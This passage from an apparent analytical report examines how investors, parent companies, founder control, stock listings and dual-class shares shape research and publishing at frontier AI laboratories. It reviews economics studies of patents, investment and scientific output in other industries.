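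Thinking Machines then took on computing costs that will be hard to meet without customers. In March 2026, Nvidia announced an investment in the company and a plan for Thinking Machines to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, partly to provide customisable AI "at scale". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, at least 25 times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round. The company will probably rent the capacity over several years, but it would still need much more revenue or investment. Wallstreetcn reports that Thinking Machines released its first model in July.

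Murati's deciding vote lets her refuse an investor's demand for a product, but the company still has to pay for the gigawatt of computing she plans to use. That cost may push it towards sales as strongly as any shareholder could.

### What the comparison cannot separate

Founders choose their funding and their strategy together. Sutskever co-led the OpenAI team whose requests for computing power were refused by OpenAI's managers, and then founded SSI, a company without products. Investors who wanted early sales would not have backed him, so SSI's patient funding may be more a result of his plans than a cause of them.

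There are also too few laboratories to separate the effect of funding from that of other differences. DeepSeek differs from Google DeepMind in its funding, country, access to chips and position as a challenger. If DeepSeek publishes more, any of these could be the reason. Comparing one laboratory before and after its funding changes reduces this problem. DeepSeek had the same founder, country and chip restrictions in May and November 2026, so a later turn towards secrecy or paid products would be better evidence of funding's effect than its differences from Google DeepMind are. But the change in funding is only months old, and the rival that prompted it could also affect what DeepSeek publishes.

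Differences in disclosure make the comparison even harder. A company that sells a model has customers who ask how it was tested, and outsiders can test it themselves. SSI has no customers and no model that outsiders can test. It could be doing excellent safety research or very little, and a count of its papers would be close to zero either way.

### Founder control and parent demands as substitutes for investor pressure

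The clearest finding is that research can move toward products even at companies that don't need outside money. Google and Meta could both afford to leave their researchers alone, but moved them closer to products after falling behind a rival. Having to raise money every year could still make that move faster or larger at other companies.

A parent company can also want different things from its laboratory than an investor would. An investor in a separate AI company makes money only if that company becomes more valuable. Gemini can lose money and still be profitable for Google if it keeps people using Google's search engine. Suppose a model costs $5 billion a year and earns $2 billion, but prevents the loss of $10 billion in advertising profit. The model would lose $3 billion a year as a separate business but leave the parent $7 billion better off. This makes a parent more patient with losses,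 but also gives it a reason to favour research that suits its existing business and to delay papers that could damage it.

When a founder controls a lab, much of what it does depends on that person's aims. Liang used his freedom to publish models, Sutskever used his to avoid selling anything, and Musk used his to try to increase the time people spent with Grok. Zuckerberg paid for open research for a decade and then reorganised it. Founder control can therefore protect long-range research from investors, but not from the founder changing his mind.

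Freedom from investors has not reliably led to more published safety work, either. Google DeepMind, which publishes the most safety work of these six, has a large commercial parent with a reputation to protect. DeepSeek published little on safety when it had no outside investors. The goals of whoever controls a lab seem to affect its safety research at least as much as how soon its funders need a return.

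## What studies of other companies show about ownership and research

Economists have compared thousands of firms in other industries, far more than the half-dozen leading AI laboratories. In a few cases, they found events that changed a firm's ownership for reasons unrelated to its research.

### Listings that a falling market stopped

Technology companies' patents tend to get worse after a stock market listing. But a company may choose to list just after a breakthrough, when investors will pay most for its shares. Its next inventions would then look ordinary by comparison even if it had stayed private.

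To get round this problem, Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared firms that completed a listing with firms that applied to list and then withdrew. Because weak research could itself cause a withdrawal, he also used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each application. Firms are more likely to withdraw if the market falls in that period, but such a brief fall is unlikely to affect their inventions over the next five years in any other way. It therefore works almost like a coin toss that decides which firms list.

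As an invented example, suppose 90 of 100 firms complete their listing when the market holds up, 70 of another 100 do so when it falls, and the first 100 firms' patents are later 8% worse on average. The market changed whether 20 firms in 100 listed, so those 20 must account for the whole difference. Listing must therefore have made their patents 40% worse (8% ÷ 0.2).

Bernstein's actual estimate was also a drop of about 40% in patent quality, measured by how many later patents cited each one. Firms kept patenting at the same rate, but their inventions were less influential. As a check, he looked at market movements outside the two-month period, when they could no longer affect whether a firm listed, and found no effect on its later patents.

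*Innovator's Dilemma* (Bernstein, 2017) covers nearly 2,000 technology firms and about 45,000 patents. Inventors at firms that went public were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents from those who stayed fell by 48%. The firms partly made up for this by buying other companies. About 30% of their patents over the next five years came from acquisitions, and these were better than those they produced themselves.

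Bernstein thinks stock market pressure is the most likely explanation. Quality fell less at firms whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had more job security. It fell even at the largest firms, which were best able to develop new ideas and sell existing products at the same time. But firms choose who chairs their boards, so the comparison of chief executives is weaker evidence than the main result.

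According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), the firms applied to list or withdrew between 1985 and 2003, a period that includes the dot-com crash. The 40% figure describes only firms whose plans a falling market could change, so it might not apply to a company determined to list in any market.

### Shareholder pressure or commercial strategy

European data support the main finding but suggest a different reason for it. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,467 attempted listings in 16 countries from 1997 to 2017, 430 of which were withdrawn. It uses market returns over the 30 days before each firm's decision in much the same way as Bernstein did.

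European firms also patented less after listing on the stock market. Patents that drew on knowledge new to the firm fell sharply, while those that built on its earlier work rose slightly. Profitability and sales per employee rose, and firms expanded into more countries. Larrain and colleagues concluded that listing moves firms towards selling what they already have.

Shareholders lose when managers drop a promising project to please analysts, but they may gain when managers stop exploring because a product is ready to sell. Long-range research suffers in much the same way in both cases.

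The European study mostly follows firms for only two years after listing, and a few firms hold most of the patents. The 2022 draft treated easier access to money as a secondary explanation for the results. The published version, *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), attributes the results partly to it.

The direction of these findings probably applies to AI companies, but the 40% figure does not. These companies keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them, and a training method may be obsolete before a patent on it receives many citations. Research and products also overlap more in AI than in most industries. A new reasoning model can be both a scientific advance and a product, so a company that shifts towards products does not necessarily produce less new knowledge.

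Much of the change may also come before an AI company goes public. Anthropic was already earning $17.0 billion a quarter when it listed, and OpenAI told its staff to put revenue first while it was still preparing to list. Inventors often leave after a listing because they can then sell their shares. OpenAI's staff had already sold $6.6 billion of theirs by October 2025, according to press reports, so a listing might cause fewer sudden departures there.

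### Whether listed firms invest less

Other studies compare listed firms with private firms that may never have tried to list. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) matched listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Between 2002 and 2011, the private firms invested an average of 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed firms 3.7%.

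Private firms also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities, which Asker and colleagues measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private firms increased investment by about 1.2% of assets and listed firms by about 0.3%. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to news about profits, which supports the idea that managers cut investment to protect the share price.

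The result is weak evidence about AI research because the data covered buildings and equipment but not research spending. The largest tenth of listed firms also responded to opportunities more strongly than the private firms did. Anthropic is in that tenth, and OpenAI would be if it listed.

American tax records, which do cover research spending, suggest the opposite. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) found that listed firms spent roughly 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private firms, and about the same on physical capital. When shareholders pressed harder for profits, the gap in research spending shrank but did not disappear.

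Similar firms can still differ in ways that tax records do not show. *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, partly dealt with this by following the same firms over time. These firms put a larger share of their investment into research after listing and a smaller share after going private.

This is consistent with Bernstein, because a company can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. But it makes it hard to argue that stock markets generally reduce research funding.

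### When research needs a lot of capital

Access to money matters most when a project is too expensive for its owner. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 drilling projects in the American natural gas industry. Discoveries of shale gas gave listed and private firms the same opportunity, but shale wells cost far more than ordinary ones. Listed firms increased their drilling by about 80% in the counties where shale was found, while private firms did not increase theirs. The private firms sold their shale sites to listed firms 63% of the time and to other private firms 5%.

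Patents, a closer measure of research than well drilling, show a similar pattern. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, Acharya and Xu compared 8,863 listed and 2,392 private American firms from 1994 to 2004. In industries that rely on outside capital, listed firms produced more patents, and those patents were better and more original. In industries that could pay for investment from their own profits, listing made no significant difference.

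Acharya and Xu tried several ways to isolate the effect of listing. One test compared firms that withdrew a planned listing and later completed it with firms that withdrew and never returned. The firms that returned may have had better prospects, so this test is less convincing than Bernstein's use of market movements. *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent American data and finds that firms with a greater need for outside capital are more likely to list, and that after listing they invest more and borrow on better terms.

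Chinese firms also benefited from listing on the stock market. He, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Does the Stock Market Boost Firm Innovation?*, found that listing raised both the amount and the quality of their innovation. Cong and Howell, in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, studied firms that had approval to list but were delayed by government suspensions of new listings. These firms innovated less during the delay and for years after they listed. This is stronger evidence because the firms did not choose to wait, although uncertainty about the delay may have caused some of the drop in innovation.

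Frontier AI companies resemble the shale drillers more than the software firms of the 1990s, because their research needs computing that few private owners can afford. Experiments on the largest models may be possible only under commercial pressure. Cheaper work, such as theory or studies of small models, gains less from the extra capital but faces the same pressure.

### A famous result that did not survive

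In a 2013 paper, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales found that American companies innovated more when institutions, such as pension funds and asset managers, owned more of their shares. The paper had more than 2,280 citations by late 2023. Simeth and Wehrheim (2024) reexamined the data in *On “Innovation and institutional ownership”* and found two serious problems.

The sample of 803 supposedly American firms included 19 with headquarters abroad at the time, such as Sony and Hitachi. The patent records also ended too early to include many applications, because patents take years to be granted. They listed one 1999 application from the drug company Pfizer, while a later version listed 238. After Simeth and Wehrheim corrected both problems, the positive effect disappeared, and some estimates became negative.

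The answer depended on how researchers built their measures, as it did in the dispute over common ownership and airline fares. Any patent study of today's AI companies would have the same problem with recent years, which matter most because the industry has grown so quickly.

### Companies as venture investors

Amazon, Google and Nvidia have business interests in the AI companies they fund, and many companies that run venture funds also have business interests in the start-ups they back. In *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014) examined whether start-ups with such backers innovate more than those with only independent venture investors, using start-ups that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2004.

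Start-ups with corporate backers produced about 27% more patents in the three years before going public and about 45% more in the years just after, even though they were younger, riskier and less profitable. The advantage was larger when the investor worked with related technology. Corporate funds also seemed more tolerant of failure, perhaps because they usually have no fixed date for returning money and care about more than financial returns.

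The researchers matched similar start-ups and tracked changes in patenting over time, but corporate investors may still have picked the most inventive firms. Start-ups may also patent more when a large company with its own lawyers can see their technology.

The finding gives some reason to expect a chip maker or cloud company to be patient with difficult research. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, is consistent with this. But Google and Amazon also sell Anthropic tens of billions of dollars of computing, unlike an ordinary corporate venture fund. They may tolerate a failed experiment as shareholders, but Anthropic must still pay them for the computing.

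### Scientists with time to fail

The best evidence for patient funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similar scientists who relied on government grants. At the time, the institute funded people in five-year terms, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. Government grants were shorter and tied to a particular project.

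The study followed 73 of the institute's scientists and a comparison group of winners of prestigious early-career prizes. It measured how each scientist's output changed after the appointment and gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the institute's. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, as one would expect if they were taking larger risks.

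The institute may have spotted promise that earlier publications did not reveal, and it also gave its scientists more money and prestige. The study therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from patience.

A frontier AI company could copy this arrangement for individual researchers. OpenAI's instruction that most projects should aim for about six months goes in the opposite direction. The comparison is strongest for research that needs few chips. A company is unlikely to promise a project hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing for five years without checking progress, whoever owns the company.

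### Why large companies gave up science

*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) tracked scientific papers and patents from large American companies between 1980 and 2006, along with the value investors placed on each. The number of papers per firm fell by about a fifth per decade. Investors also came to value companies' scientific work less, while they valued patents as much as before.

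Companies still used science in their inventions but did less of it themselves. One reason may be that they could increasingly rely on universities and start-ups. Tighter secrecy alone did not seem to explain the decline. The study describes a long trend without an event that changed some firms and not others, so it cannot show that shareholders caused the decline. Companies also faced foreign competition and narrowed their focus to core businesses in the same years.

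A similar retreat from research is less likely at AI companies, because they can leave less of the work to universities, which cannot afford to train frontier models. AI companies are more likely to cut back on publishing, since a rival can use a published method within weeks. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that companies did more science when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. The delays to Google DeepMind's papers fit that finding.

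### Founders with extra votes

If pressure from shareholders harms long-term research, giving founders extra votes through a dual-class share structure might protect it. These structures are now common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found them at 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, and at 41% of all listings. The average since 1980 is about 10%. Anthropic followed this trend. Its founders control 50.1% of general votes with about a tenth of the shares.

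Ritter also calculated how shares performed over their first three years, for listings from 1980 to 2024:

| Type of company | Share structure | Listings | Average return | Difference from similar listed firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology | Single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other | Dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
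| Other | Single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The difference among technology firms is large, but the extra votes may not have caused it. Founders with the most promising companies can demand the most control. A few huge successes can also raise the average return. If nine companies each lose half their value and the tenth gains 1,000%, the average return is 55%.

More recent listings look worse. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) found weaker average returns since 2011 at companies with unequal voting rights. Shares in 79% of these companies fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, compared with 50% of single-class companies. Neither set of returns measures research, and a company can produce good returns for shareholders while cutting its most ambitious projects.

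Researchers disagree about how dual-class shares, which give some shareholders extra votes, affect a company's value. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, reviewed two decades of studies and found the evidence inconclusive. The most consistent pattern they describe is that any benefit comes early and then fades. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared 563 pairs of similar firms and found that dual-class firms were worth about 14% more, relative to their assets, in the year they listed, but less from the seventh year.

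Kim and Michaely studied 920 dual-class firms from 1971 to 2015 and found that innovation also declined as the firms aged, relative to single-class firms. A founder's special knowledge may be most valuable while a company is young, but the extra votes often last much longer. Anthropic's founders could keep their voting majority for decades. The firms in the study chose their own share structures, so the comparison doesn't prove that those structures caused the decline, but the findings still suggest that a permanent voting majority is harder to justify than a temporary one.

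Extra votes do not seem to make chief executives impossible to remove. According to Adams and Ferreira, a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman found that chief executives at 79 dual-class firms resigned or were replaced by their boards at a rate of 7.0% a year, compared with 7.6% at similar single-class firms. The sample is small, but it is fairly relevant to AI because the firms are venture-backed. At Anthropic, the trust's power to choose most directors gives the board another reason not to defer to the founders.

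A more serious concern is that insiders' voting control can shield poor decisions. Masulis, Wang and Xie studied 503 dual-class firms from 1995 to 2003 and found that acquisitions were worse for shareholders, and executives' pay was higher, where insiders' votes most exceeded their economic stake. This study also could not establish cause, but the votes that protect a ten-year research programme could also protect a bad acquisition. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart at the time, as Meta's shareholders found when the company spent billions on virtual reality.

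Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares while keeping their votes. In a study of 142 American firms that adopted dual-class shares after listing, Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka found that investment and profitability rose where insiders then sold part of their stake. They argued that owners become more willing to take risks when less of their own wealth is in the company. At an AI company, those risks could include funding research with a distant return or releasing a model before anyone understands it well.
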